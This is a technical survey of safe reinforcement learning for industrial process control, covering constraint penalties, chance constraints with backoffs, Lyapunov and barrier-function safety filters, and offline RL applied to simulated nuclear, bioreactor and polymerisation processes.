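Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, compared learned multipliers with fixed penalties on a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant cooled by molten salt. The plant should follow electricity demand as it falls by up to half. The policy chooses only the power level, while three PID controllers handle the reactor and the pumps. One temperature in the secondary salt loop has a minimum and another has a maximum, because repeated swings wear out components.

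Sun and colleagues first required the limits to hold for the whole run with a stated probability. They then replaced this requirement with a bound on the average number of violations, using the argument about failed batches above. To allow for discounting, they multiplied the bound by 1 − γ. For runs of 2,250 steps, this works if γ is at least 0.9974, and at that value it makes the bound almost 400 times smaller. Their multipliers start at zero and can only rise, which prevents oscillation but leaves the policy too cautious if a multiplier ever overshoots.

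The table shows the share of time in violation over 30 test runs:

| Penalty weight | Time in violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 36.98% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.23% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

The learned multipliers clearly beat the two lowest weights, but their advantage over 0.4 is less certain. Raising the fixed weight from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the violations, which suggests that chance in training can change the result by about as much as that advantage. The type of network mattered more. A policy with a memory of earlier steps, also trained with learned multipliers, was in violation 7.96% of the time. The practical benefit of learning the multiplier is not having to try five weights to find a good one.

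The best policy still missed the original requirement. It violated the limits 0.15% of the time, or about three steps per run, whereas the derived bound allows an average well below one. The violations were tiny, however, and their average distance beyond the limits was about 20,000 times smaller than at the weight of 0.1.

All these tests used a fast approximation of the plant, because the full simulator takes days to compute one load change. When Sun and colleagues connected a policy trained in the same way to the full simulator, it followed demand well until a temperature approached its limit. Then its power commands began to oscillate and disturbed other parts of the plant, even though the researchers had capped how fast the commands could change. They suspect that the approximation, built from smooth load changes, did not capture how sharply reactor power responds to abrupt ones.

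### From an average to a probability

Process engineers had already tried to replace the average with a probability in 2020. A *joint chance constraint* covers every limit and the whole batch at once:

Pr(every limit holds at every step) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.01, 99 batches in 100 must stay within all limits from start to finish. This is much stricter than requiring 99% for each limit at each step, which would leave 79% of batches free of violations if a batch had 12 steps and two limits and violations were independent.

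Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, tested probabilistic constraints on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The policy sets the light intensity and nitrate feed, and is rewarded mainly for the final pigment concentration. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg per litre, and the pigment must not exceed 11 mg per gram of biomass. The study does not derive either limit from a hazard analysis.

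They enforce the probability with backoffs, in four steps:

1. Train a policy with no margin.
2. Simulate 1,000 batches. For each limit at each step, measure the distance from the average to a high percentile. Suppose, for illustration, that nitrate averages 790 mg per litre at some step and exceeds 830 in 1% of batches. The first backoff is then 40, and the policy must aim to stay below 760.
3. Multiply all the backoffs for a limit by a common factor, retrain the policy, simulate again and count the batches without a violation.
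4. Choose the next factor with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for quantities that are expensive to calculate, and repeat until the share of successful batches is just high enough.

The search took at most 13 rounds, each starting from an earlier policy. The training reward still includes a penalty, but it applies to the tightened limit. An imperfect penalty is therefore usable, because a small overshoot stays within the margin and does not cross the true limit.

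In the first test, the equations were known, but the starting concentrations and three growth constants varied at random. Without backoffs, 51% of batches met both limits, about what one would expect from a policy that steers the average batch right up to a limit. With backoffs, nearly all did. In the second test, the policy learned without the equations, using a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions) fitted to only eight batches. Backoffs raised the share there from 24% to 97%.

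### Predicting the worst moment ahead

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, added foresight. Their method builds on Q-learning, which trains a network Q(x, u) to predict the total future reward of taking action u in state x. For each limit they trained a second network, G, to predict the largest violation from now until the end of the batch:

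ĝ_t = max over t′ ≥ t of g_t′

Here g is the distance above the limit, negative while the process is below it. In the example reactor from the introduction, at 95 °C with the cooling fully open, g is −5. But the temperature will pass 100 °C whatever the controller does, so ĝ is positive, and a well-trained network would output a positive value.

At each step, the controller searches for the action with the highest Q among those that satisfy

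G(x, u) + b ≤ 0

where b is the backoff. The margin is necessary even if the network has learned well. The network learns a typical value of the worst violation from simulated batches that differ at random, so many batches will turn out worse than its prediction. Pan and colleagues tuned one backoff per limit with Broyden's method, a standard way to solve equations numerically, until the desired share of simulated batches met the limit.

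They used the same bioreactor and then a harder process with a safety limit. The second process is a four-hour batch in which one reaction gives off heat and another absorbs it. The controller sets the feed rate and the jacket temperature every 24 minutes, and the reactor must stay below 420 K and hold less than 800 litres. For this reactor, they relaxed the permitted failure rate from 1% to 10%.

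| Process | Permitted failures | Failures without backoffs | Failures with backoffs | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor, known equations (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 1% | 49% | 0% | 2% |
| Bioreactor, model from eight batches (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 5% | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Bioreactor (Pan and colleagues) | 1% | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Exothermic reactor (Pan and colleagues) | 10% | 44% | 9% | 22% |

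Backoffs reduced performance only slightly on the bioreactor with known equations, but substantially on the reactor that could overheat. Even with backoffs, one in eleven batches in the second reactor exceeded the safety temperature. The true number may be higher, because sampling would miss a temperature peak between two measurements.

Pan and colleagues also ran a nonlinear MPC, which failed in 53% of batches on the bioreactor and 66% on the exothermic reactor. They present this as an argument for reinforcement learning, but the comparison shows the value of backoffs more than that of the learning method. The MPC assumed average values for the uncertain constants and had no backoffs, although backoffs were already in use with MPC. On the bioreactor, Q-learning without backoffs failed more often than the MPC did.

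### Constraints in PC-Gym

Studies like these are hard to compare when each has its own simulator. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source collection of simulated processes that any standard learning algorithm can use. The user lists the constrained variables with their bounds, such as a temperature between 321 K and 327 K. After every step, the program reports whether the process broke a bound, and the user can include this result in a penalty, a separate cost or a tally for the final evaluation.

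The demonstration compares two policies for a stirred-tank reactor, one with a linear penalty and one without. Both had to follow changes in the target concentration while keeping the temperature within its bounds. The published violation probability is 0.0727 without the penalty and 0.0003 with it. An MPC with perfect knowledge of the process had no violations.

The paper defines this number, 0.0003, as the share of runs with any violation, but the smallest nonzero share possible with 50 runs is 0.02. The number is consistent with one violation in 3,000 steps (50 runs of 60 steps each), which would mean the penalised policy failed in one run out of 50, or 2%. Reading 0.0003 as a rate per run would therefore make the policy seem more than 60 times safer than it was in the test.

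### What the stated probability covers

A chance constraint applies to the finished policy, and the method of Pan and colleagues deliberately allows violations during training. Its backoffs start negative, so the first policies may aim for nitrate levels of up to 1,300 mg per litre. Almost all early actions are also random. The bioreactor policy trained on 200,000 simulated batches of ten days each, equivalent to more than 5,000 years of operation.

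Pan and colleagues recommend starting training in a simulator rather than on the plant, perhaps from a policy that imitates an existing controller. Their scheme then continues training on the real process to correct for errors in the model. The probability they calculated applies only to the policy before those corrections, and every update would require new simulations to recalculate it.

The probability of satisfying the constraints applies only to the simulated uncertainty. Petsagkourakis and colleagues describe the growth constants as 10% uncertain. Pan and colleagues, who use the same constants, specify that the variance is 10% of the mean, which makes the standard deviation only about 2% of the mean. A real culture could easily vary more than that.

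PC-Gym tests two policies outside their training range, though without a temperature limit. The policies were trained on a reactor with feed temperatures from 330 to 370 K. Within that range, the policy that reacted more strongly did better. At 375 K, only 5 K above the range, it overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked, while the policy that reacted less strongly did better.

### How many runs for one in 10,000

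Engineers accept stated probabilities, because layer of protection analysis uses frequencies and a failure rate per batch can be converted into one. In a plant that runs 1,000 batches a year, one failure per 10,000 batches means one failure every ten years, which is the rate assumed for the learned policy in the earlier example with a trip and a relief valve. The exothermic reactor's 9% failure rate would mean 90 failures a year.

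Such a rate needs evidence. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the lowest success rate that is compatible with a test at a chosen confidence. If all n batches succeed, the bound is ε^(1/n) at a confidence of 1 − ε. For 1,000 batches and 99% confidence, it is 99.54%, so the true failure rate could still be almost one in 200. (The formula in the paper has ε where the standard one has 1 − ε. Anyone who copies it will get 99.999% from the same test.)

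| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure, 95% confidence | Runs without a failure, 99% confidence | Runs if one fails, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |

The 1% failure rate that Pan and colleagues report for the bioreactor comes from four failures in 400 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

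A policy also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. A policy with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. The test should also use new simulations, because the tuning tries up to 13 sets of backoffs and keeps one that passes, which makes it more likely that the chosen set passed by luck.

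Running 30,000 simulations is feasible with a fast simulator. The controller for the exothermic reactor takes 0.03 seconds per decision and makes ten decisions per batch, so the decisions for all the runs would take two and a half hours. The full nuclear simulator takes one day per run, so the same number of runs would take about 80 years on a single machine.

Simulating more batches cannot correct a wrong assumption about the spread. Suppose the peak temperature follows a normal distribution and exceeds the limit in one simulated batch in 10,000, which puts the limit 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If the real spread is 25% larger than the simulated one, the real failure rate is one in 680, and even a million simulated batches would not reveal the difference. Engineers can simulate a wider spread to be safe, but this requires larger backoffs.

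Stricter targets also require larger backoffs. Under the same normal distribution, going from one failure in ten to one in 10,000 requires a margin 2.9 times as large. The exothermic reactor lost 22% of its production under the weaker target. If the loss grew in proportion to the margin, which is only a rough guide, the stricter target would reduce production by more than 60%.

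## Unstable reactors held by Lyapunov and barrier functions

Lyapunov and barrier functions turn a requirement on the process's whole future into an inequality that a program can check at the current state. If every state the process can reach has an allowed action that satisfies the inequality, and the controller always takes one, the requirement holds in every run. Engineers don't need to count failures over thousands of simulated batches or divide the state space into cells, which limited the invariant-set calculation to small processes. But they do need to find a suitable function, which is harder than it may appear for a reactor that can run away.

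### Settling at a target and staying below a limit

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the process is from its target state x*. In the definition that Kushwaha and Biron give, it satisfies

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, dV/dt ≤ 0

If V falls everywhere except at the target, the process settles there. A *control Lyapunov function* only requires that, at every state, some allowed action keeps V from rising.

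The stirred tank that the Safety Supervisor controlled can serve as an example. Its target is the unstable steady state at 350 K and 0.5 mol of reactant per litre. A simple candidate is

V = (T − 350)² + 1,000·(c − 0.5)²

At 352 K and 0.5 mol per litre, V falls if the temperature falls, which requires coolant below about 295 K. But a stable controller can keep V falling and still cross the 355 K limit on the way to its target. A reactor that starts at 350 K and 0.7 mol per litre has V = 40, and it could warm to 356 K while V falls, because (356 − 350)² adds only 36 to V.

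A barrier function h is positive inside a chosen set of states and zero at its edge. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) Take h = 355 − T and α = 1 per minute. When the reactor is 5 K below the limit, its temperature may rise at up to 5 K per minute. At 1 K below, it may rise at only 1 K per minute, and at the limit not at all. The condition does nothing to bring the reactor back to 350 K.

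### The smallest change to the action

The coolant temperature T_c, which is the controller's action, enters the stirred tank's temperature equation linearly, with a coefficient of 2.092 per minute. The barrier condition is therefore a linear limit on the action, even though the reaction itself is strongly nonlinear. A filter can use this to correct a proposed action u_RL by solving, at each step,

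minimise (u − u_RL)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints. A computer solves a small one almost instantly. A Lyapunov filter is the same program with dV/dt ≤ 0 as the constraint.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the solution when there is one barrier function and no bounds on the action. The program calculates η = dh/dt + α·h for the proposed action. If η is zero or more, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the program shifts the action just far enough to bring η to zero, which for the reactor means making the coolant colder by −η/2.092. With several actuators, a set of weights determines how far each one moves, so an engineer can have the filter change the coolant before changing the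 feed. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to several limits by merging them into one smooth function. This greatly reduces the computation needed to train with the filter in the loop.

The filter works only if the action directly affects dh/dt. A limit on the reactant concentration does not meet this requirement, because the coolant does not appear in the equation for dc/dt. The coolant changes the temperature, which changes the reaction rate and so the concentration. High-order barrier functions, which *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for robots, extend the barrier condition to higher derivatives of h. In a real reactor, the temperature limit would need them too if the jacket water took time to reach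 the requested temperature.

### When no coolant is cold enough

At 354 K, h = 1 and the reactor temperature may rise by at most 1 K per minute. The temperature equation then gives the warmest coolant the filter allows. The coolant supply temperature ranges from 285 to 315 K.

| Reactant | Heating by the reaction | Warmest acceptable coolant | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mol/L | 111 K/min | 303 K | Yes |
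| 0.5 mol/L | 139 K/min | 290 K | Yes |
| 0.6 mol/L | 166 K/min | 277 K | No |

If the policy outputs a coolant temperature of 300 K at 0.5 mol per litre, the filter sends 290 K instead. At 0.6 mol per litre the quadratic program has no solution, because even with coolant at 285 K the reactor heats up at 18 K per minute.

A larger α does not help. With α = 20 per minute, the filter would accept coolant at 285 K in this state because the condition would allow the temperature to rise by 20 K per minute. But at 355 K, α·h is zero for any α, and the reactor reaches that temperature with too much reactant for full cooling to stop the rise.

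So a limit from a hazard study is not by itself a valid barrier function when the actuators have limits. A valid function has to include the concentration as well, as the control-invariant set did. For this reactor, the model's equations give a simple answer for the upper limit. Between 345 and 355 K, full cooling satisfies the barrier condition at every state with

T + 30·c ≤ 370

and any action that satisfies the condition also keeps the reactor in this region. The state with 0.5 mol per litre gives 369 and is inside it. The one with 0.6 gives 372 and is outside. A filter based on 355 − T is therefore sound if the reactor starts in the region and the model is exact. The lower limit of 345 K needs a condition of its own.

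Many filters avoid having no solution by adding a *slack variable*, an amount by which the program may break the barrier condition with a penalty. The program then always returns an action, in this case coolant at about 285 K, which is the best available choice but still lets the reactor cross the limit. Kushwaha and Biron warn that slack turns strict safety into a penalty that someone has to tune and monitor. An engineer should at least log every use of slack, because the guarantee no longer holds when it is used.

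### Lyapunov terms as a training aid

A certificate can also act during training only. Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, add Lyapunov-style penalties to four standard learning algorithms, PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. They simulate a stirred tank of the same kind in PC-Gym, with coolant from 250 to 350 K. This wide range makes the task easier. It would have made coolant at 277 K available in the worked example.

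The reward at each step is minus the squared error between the reactor temperature and its setpoint. The *critic*, the network that predicts total future reward, should therefore never output a positive value. Torraca Neto and colleagues take L = −Q, the predicted total of future errors, as their Lyapunov candidate. (PPO predicts a value V for each state, so there they use L = −V.) For the other three algorithms, the critic minimises roughly

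(Q − target)² + λ_pos·max(0, Q) + λ_der·max(0, Q_prev − Q)

The middle term penalises positive predictions, which would make L negative. The last term should keep L from rising.

The choice of L is natural. If a controller brings the reactor to its setpoint, less and less error remains ahead of it. Discounting weakens the argument, though. Without disturbances, an exact L follows

L_next = (L − e²)/γ

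where e is the present error and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, L falls only while the present squared error exceeds 1% of L. A policy that starts well and then lets the error grow can have a rising L even though the critic predicts its rewards perfectly.

The last penalty also compares the wrong quantities for a Lyapunov certificate. Q_prev is the critic's prediction for the same batch of data one training update earlier, whereas the Lyapunov condition compares L at successive states of the reactor. The penalty discourages the network from lowering its predictions, which may steady the training, but it does not test whether L falls as the reactor runs. In the printed PPO formula, both penalties have the opposite sign to that given in the text. This may be a misprint, but it makes the PPO result hard to interpret.

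Torraca Neto and colleagues tested each policy in 20 episodes with the same starting state and the same setpoint changes, which differed from those in training. Only the measurement noise varied, from 0 to 0.5%. They compared the policies with a nonlinear MPC that had perfect knowledge of the process model and state, which they treat as the performance ceiling. Without the new terms, PPO and SAC overshot and oscillated after the setpoint changed at 15 minutes, PPO most of all. Adding the terms reduced overshoot and variability for all four algorithms, and rewards were generally higher and more consistent for SAC, PPO and DDPG. The paper shows these results as graphs and gives no violation counts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

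Part of the improvement may have come from tuning. The versions with Lyapunov terms had two extra weights, λ_pos and λ_der, which an automatic search adjusted along with the other settings. The comparison also appears to use only one trained policy per algorithm and version. Policies trained with identical settings varied widely in the invariant-set study, so a difference between two single policies could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole improvement, however, because all four algorithms improved.

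The method is a training aid and does not guarantee that a temperature limit will hold. Torraca Neto and colleagues distinguish stability from staying within safety bounds and aim only for stability. Their penalties can encourage L to fall on the training data, but no program checks this condition once the policy runs. The method has the advantage of needing no separate process model and no optimisation at runtime, and it could make a policy steadier before a safety filter is applied. Setpoint changes remain a weakness. When the setpoint moved, the critic's predictions jumped more in the new PPO and SAC versions, and the researchers suggest suspending the penalties at such moments.

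### A value function that is also a certificate

Wang and Wu (2024) design the cost that the policy minimises so that the total future cost is itself the certificate. This certificate is a *control Lyapunov-barrier function*, a single function that is lowest at the target and high in the unsafe region. Wang (2023) summarises the method in *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control*.

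The argument is short. Let W(x) be the total future cost from state x, without discounting. As the process runs, it pays part of that cost, so the amount still to come falls:

dW/dt = −(cost per unit of time) ≤ 0

Suppose W is below some level w at the start and above w throughout the unsafe region. Because W never rises, the process cannot enter that region. The decrease in W also brings the process to its target. One function is therefore enough to prove that the policy that minimises the cost is both safe and stable.

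The learning method, *policy iteration*, calculates W for the current policy, improves the policy by choosing the actions that lower W fastest relative to their penalty, and repeats. A neural network represents W because W usually has no known formula. Another network learns the barrier part from process data labelled safe or unsafe. *Machine‐learning‐based construction of barrier functions and models for safe model predictive control* uses a neural network for a similar purpose inside an MPC.

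The theory requires an *admissible* initial policy, one that already keeps the process stable and safe. Without one the method cannot start, because a process that never settles has an infinite total cost, and the first calculation of W has no finite answer. Constant coolant would not qualify for the stirred tank, whose steady state is unstable, so engineers would have to supply a working controller first. The labelled data must also represent the unsafe region well. Data from normal operation contain few unsafe states, and a plant cannot overheat its reactor to collect more, so they would have to come from a simulator or past incidents.

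Wang includes the network's generalisation error, its error on states outside the training data, in the proofs of stability and safety, which improves on treating the learned function as exact. But a bound on that error must hold in every state the reactor can reach, and a small average error on test data does not prove that it does. If W should fall by 2 units during a step and the network may be wrong by 3 at either end, the network can predict that fall while W actually rises.

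The evidence from reactors is weaker than the theory. Wang states in the abstract that a chemical process example shows the method's effectiveness, but does not give the number of runs or violations there. Devarakonda and colleagues also credit the method with theoretical stability and safety, but give no figures. This work therefore supports a conditional claim, that the optimal policy is safe if the assumptions hold. It leaves open how often a trained network would break a limit on a reactor with a different heat of reaction.

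Other chemical engineers have taken a similar approach. According to Devarakonda and colleagues, Kim and Lee designed their network so that its value function had to be a control Lyapunov function. They calculated the action with a modified version of Sontag's formula, which gives a stabilising action directly from the function's slope. Kim and Kim added barrier terms for limits on states and inputs. *Safe Transfer-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems*, a later paper from Wang's group, presents a transfer-learning method that combines a Lyapunov network with a control-invariant set.

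### Finding a function that is valid

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* notes that the main challenge is constructing a barrier function whose safe region the bounded actuators can hold. Using the function is then easy. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, report that no universal method exists for constructing one. Convex optimisation can find barrier functions for linear systems and some others, such as polynomial ones. For general nonlinear processes, most functions come from hand design or rules of thumb, and these can be unsafe or far too cautious. The example with 355 − T was unsafe. Keeping the reactor below 340 K would be too cautious because it would rule out normal operation.

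He and colleagues propose starting from a barrier function that is known to be valid but covers only a small region, calculated from a linear approximation around the target. An optimisation then finds states from which the process can reach that region within k steps without breaking a limit. These states can be added to the region. The region never shrinks as k increases, and the function is valid at every k, so an engineer can stop increasing k once the region is large enough. A network is then trained on the result, because solving the optimisation at every state would take too long.

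A barrier function learned by a neural network again has approximation error. To allow for this error, He and colleagues require an action that moves the process at least a fixed distance inside the region, whereas an ordinary barrier function only requires one that keeps the process from leaving. A network with a small enough error then still represents a valid barrier function. They assume a fully known model in most of the paper and test the method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls.

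Another approach checks in advance whether the quadratic program has a solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculate the region in which the filter always has a solution, for linear systems with straight-edged limits. Their test also identifies conflicts that no choice of gain, the counterpart of α, can remove. The reactor at 355 K with too much reactant has a conflict of this kind, but a linear test would cover the reactor only near one operating point because the reaction rate depends exponentially on temperature.

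Some methods search for counterexamples to a learned certificate. In the loop Kushwaha and Biron describe, a program looks for states where the certificate fails, adds them to the training data and trains again. If it can prove that none remain, the certificate is valid for the model. The proof takes more computation as the network and the number of state variables grow, so this approach again suits small processes better. Barrier functions can also be computed by simulating a backup policy, which avoids the need for an explicit formula.

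### Model error and the seconds between samples

A barrier filter calculates dh/dt from a model, and in an exothermic reactor a small relative error in the modelled heating or cooling causes a large error in dh/dt. At 354 K and 0.5 mol per litre, the filter accepts coolant at 290 K because the model predicts that the temperature will rise by 1 K per minute. That prediction is the difference between heating of 139 K per minute and cooling of almost the same size, so if the real reaction gives off 5% more heat, the temperature rises by 8 K per minute.

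Robust barrier functions tighten the condition by the largest error the designer expects. To allow for 5% more heat, the filter would have to require coolant at 287 K or below, which leaves only 2 K of the available range and shrinks the region in which the filter has a solution. Allowing for 10% would rule out this state, because the coolant would have to be colder than 284 K, which is outside the available range.

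Learning the model error can recover some of the lost range. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) puts a barrier filter around a policy during training while also learning the unknown part of the dynamics. The method guarantees safety with high probability throughout learning, and it had no violations in tests on a pendulum and on cars following one another. The filter enforces its condition at every step, but the guarantee for the real process is a chance constraint that depends on the learned error bound.

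The study also addresses a side effect of filtering during training. If a policy proposes 305 K and the filter sends 290 K, the algorithm may attribute the reactor's good response to 305 K, so the policy never learns to cool by itself. In one version of the method, which Kushwaha and Biron describe, the controller adds its earlier corrections to each new proposal. The policy then explores around actions the filter has already corrected, and it learned faster.

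The inequality for dh/dt must hold continuously, but a digital controller checks it only when it takes a sample. Suppose the reactor is at 354.95 K with 0.35 mol per litre. Coolant at 307.7 K satisfies the condition exactly, and the temperature initially rises at 0.05 K per minute. But the concentration is increasing, so the reaction speeds up. With the coolant unchanged, the temperature passes 355 K after about three seconds and reaches 355.2 K by the next sample, at six seconds.

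The discrete-time condition uses the predicted next state instead:

h(x_next) ≥ β·h(x), with β between 0 and 1

With β = 0.9 and samples every six seconds, this condition corresponds to an α of about 1 per minute. It rejects coolant at 307.7 K but would accept coolant about 1 K colder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this form especially natural for reinforcement learning, which also works in steps. Like the Safety Supervisor's check, it does not cover the time between samples.

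This makes the optimisation harder, because the next state of a nonlinear process generally depends nonlinearly on the action, and the filter may no longer be a quadratic program. He and colleagues therefore learn a function of both state and action, shaped so that the program stays easy to solve. This is hardly necessary for a single coolant temperature, because a computer could test a few hundred values between 285 and 315 K.

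### When stability and safety conflict

When a filter enforces both the Lyapunov and barrier conditions, the two can contradict each other. If an operator mistakenly enters a setpoint of 356 K, above the 355 K temperature limit, the Lyapunov condition requires the reactor to keep warming near the limit, while the barrier condition forbids it. Limits on cooling can cause the same conflict even when the setpoint is sensible.

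The usual reply makes only stability negotiable. In the combined program that Kushwaha and Biron present, the filter solves

minimise (u − u_RL)² + K·δ subject to dV/dt ≤ δ, dh/dt ≥ −α·h and δ ≥ 0

The slack δ lets the Lyapunov function V rise, subject to a penalty K, but the barrier condition cannot be relaxed. With the mistaken setpoint, the reactor would stay below 355 K and never reach its target. A hazard constraint should take priority over reaching the target, although the reactor loses its stability guarantee while δ is positive.

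*Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control* (2023) trains the critic as a single Lyapunov-barrier function from samples, without an explicit model. This removes the contradiction between two separate functions, as in Wang's method, but the certificate then depends on the quality of the samples. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) keeps separate Lyapunov and barrier constraints and adds a backup controller for when the policy cannot satisfy both, though this controller cannot compensate for insufficient cooling.

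### A reactor that settles on its limit

A barrier filter can also keep a process safe but prevent it from reaching its target. Chen and colleagues review results showing that this can happen even when the controller alone would bring the process to its target from any starting state. With the filter added, the process may stop at a new resting point, circle endlessly or drift away without bound. Some of the new resting points are stable, so the process returns to them after a small disturbance.

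When the filter corrects an action, it sets dh/dt = −α·h. If the reactor comes to rest while the filter is correcting, dh/dt is zero, so h is also zero and the reactor sits exactly on its limit. In the model, this happens at 355 K and 0.41 mol per litre, with coolant at about 299 K. If the policy kept proposing 305 K coolant there, the filter would correct every action and the reactor would stay at this point indefinitely. The barrier condition would still be satisfied, but the reactor would have no margin for warm feed or a sensor error.

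Chen and colleagues respond by tuning the controller and the filter together. Their method simulates the filtered process from many starting states and adjusts the controller's gains, the constant α and the weights in the quadratic program so that more paths end at the target. Every controller it tries is stable without the filter. In simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, this removed stable unwanted resting points while keeping the process in the safe set. If the safe set has a hole, such as an obstacle in the middle of a room, at least one unwanted resting point always remains. At best, it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the process away from it.

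The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not yet apply to a neural network on an exothermic reactor. Engineers can still guard against the effect by defining h from the operating limit, so that a reactor held at that limit stays below the alarm and the trip, and by raising an alarm when the filter has corrected the policy for several minutes without a break.

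## A polymerisation reactor controlled from historical data

A barrier filter needs a model of the process, and most of the policies described so far were trained in a simulator. Many plants have neither, but they have years of recorded temperatures, flows and valve positions. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on such records alone. The algorithm never tries an action on the plant, so training cannot break a limit there. The risk comes later, when the policy starts controlling the plant and chooses actions that nobody has tried.

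### Actions missing from the records

Q-learning, the basis of Pan and colleagues' bioreactor controller, trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the value of action a in state s. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is taken over every allowed action, including those that no operator took in that state. The network has no data on those actions, so their values are guesses, and the highest guess tends to be an overestimate. Suppose ten untried coolant temperatures are all worth 100, and the network's estimates err at random with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 115. That estimate enters the target for the previous step, so the errors accumulate. With γ = 0.9, an excess of 15 at every step builds up to 135.

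A policy that can explore corrects such an error by trying the action and receiving a low reward. A policy trained offline cannot try the action, so the error stays and the policy learns to prefer that action. Records from a well-run plant make this worse because careful operators avoid dangerous actions, which leaves little evidence in the data that those actions are dangerous.

New actions also lead to new states, so a policy can cause distribution shift even when the plant has not changed. A second kind of shift occurs when the cooling jacket fouls or the feedstock changes, because the same actions then have different results. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions helps with the first kind but not the second.

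The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network to copy the recorded actions. It needs no value estimates, but it also copies the operators' mistakes. *Implicit Q-learning* tries to copy only the better actions. It learns a value V(s) for each state from recorded actions alone, and in the version described below, actions that did better than V count nine times as much as actions that did worse. If operators chose equally often between two actions worth 60 and 100, V would be 96, well above the average of 80. V then replaces the maximum in the formula above, so the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the records. Finally, the algorithm trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, with much more weight on those whose Q exceeds V.

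### Start-ups and grade changes

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a July 2025 study from Imperial College London and Shell, applies both methods to a simulated polymerisation reactor. Monomer, solvent and an initiator flow continuously into a one-cubic-metre tank. The initiator breaks up into radicals, which link the monomer into polymer and release heat. Every 30 minutes the controller adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. It receives noisy measurements of the monomer, polymer and reactor temperature, but no measurements of the initiator or radicals.

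The researchers simulated three tasks. Start-up takes the reactor from no polymer to 100 kg per cubic metre at 350 K. A "grade change down" moves it to 90 kg per cubic metre at 355 K, and a "grade change up" moves it back. To imitate a plant's records, they ran each task 100 times, for 100 hours per run, under PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) with gains drawn at random from a tenfold range. Cautious gains left the reactor short of its target by the end of the run, and aggressive ones risked a runaway during start-up or the grade change down.

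Neither learning method can correct an unsafe action once the policy is running, so the researchers added a correction at runtime. They trained another network to predict a cost, the sum of the two setpoint errors:

c = |polymer error| + |temperature error|

At each step the policy proposes an action a, and the program moves it a little in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

a ← a − η·(slope of predicted cost with respect to a)

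The step size η needed tuning because large steps could cause overshoot and instability. The table gives the average reward on a scale where the worst PI run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Cloning with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
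| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

Cloning did badly on the upward grade change because most of the recorded controllers were slow and the network copied them. The correction fixed much of this. For Q-learning, the correction barely changed the average score, but it raised the worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1 and lowered the average start-up score by about two points. That is a good trade-off for a hazardous process, provided that the score measures the hazard.

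### Why the less accurate model steered better

The cost network is *convex* in the action, meaning that for any given state its predicted cost is bowl-shaped over the possible actions, so the correction can't get stuck in a separate dip. An ordinary network of the same size predicted the cost more accurately, with an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) against 0.73 for the convex one. (The paper describes these figures as results on test data in the text, but on training data in the caption.) Yet over 100 simulated grade changes, the convex network brought the cost down more steadily.

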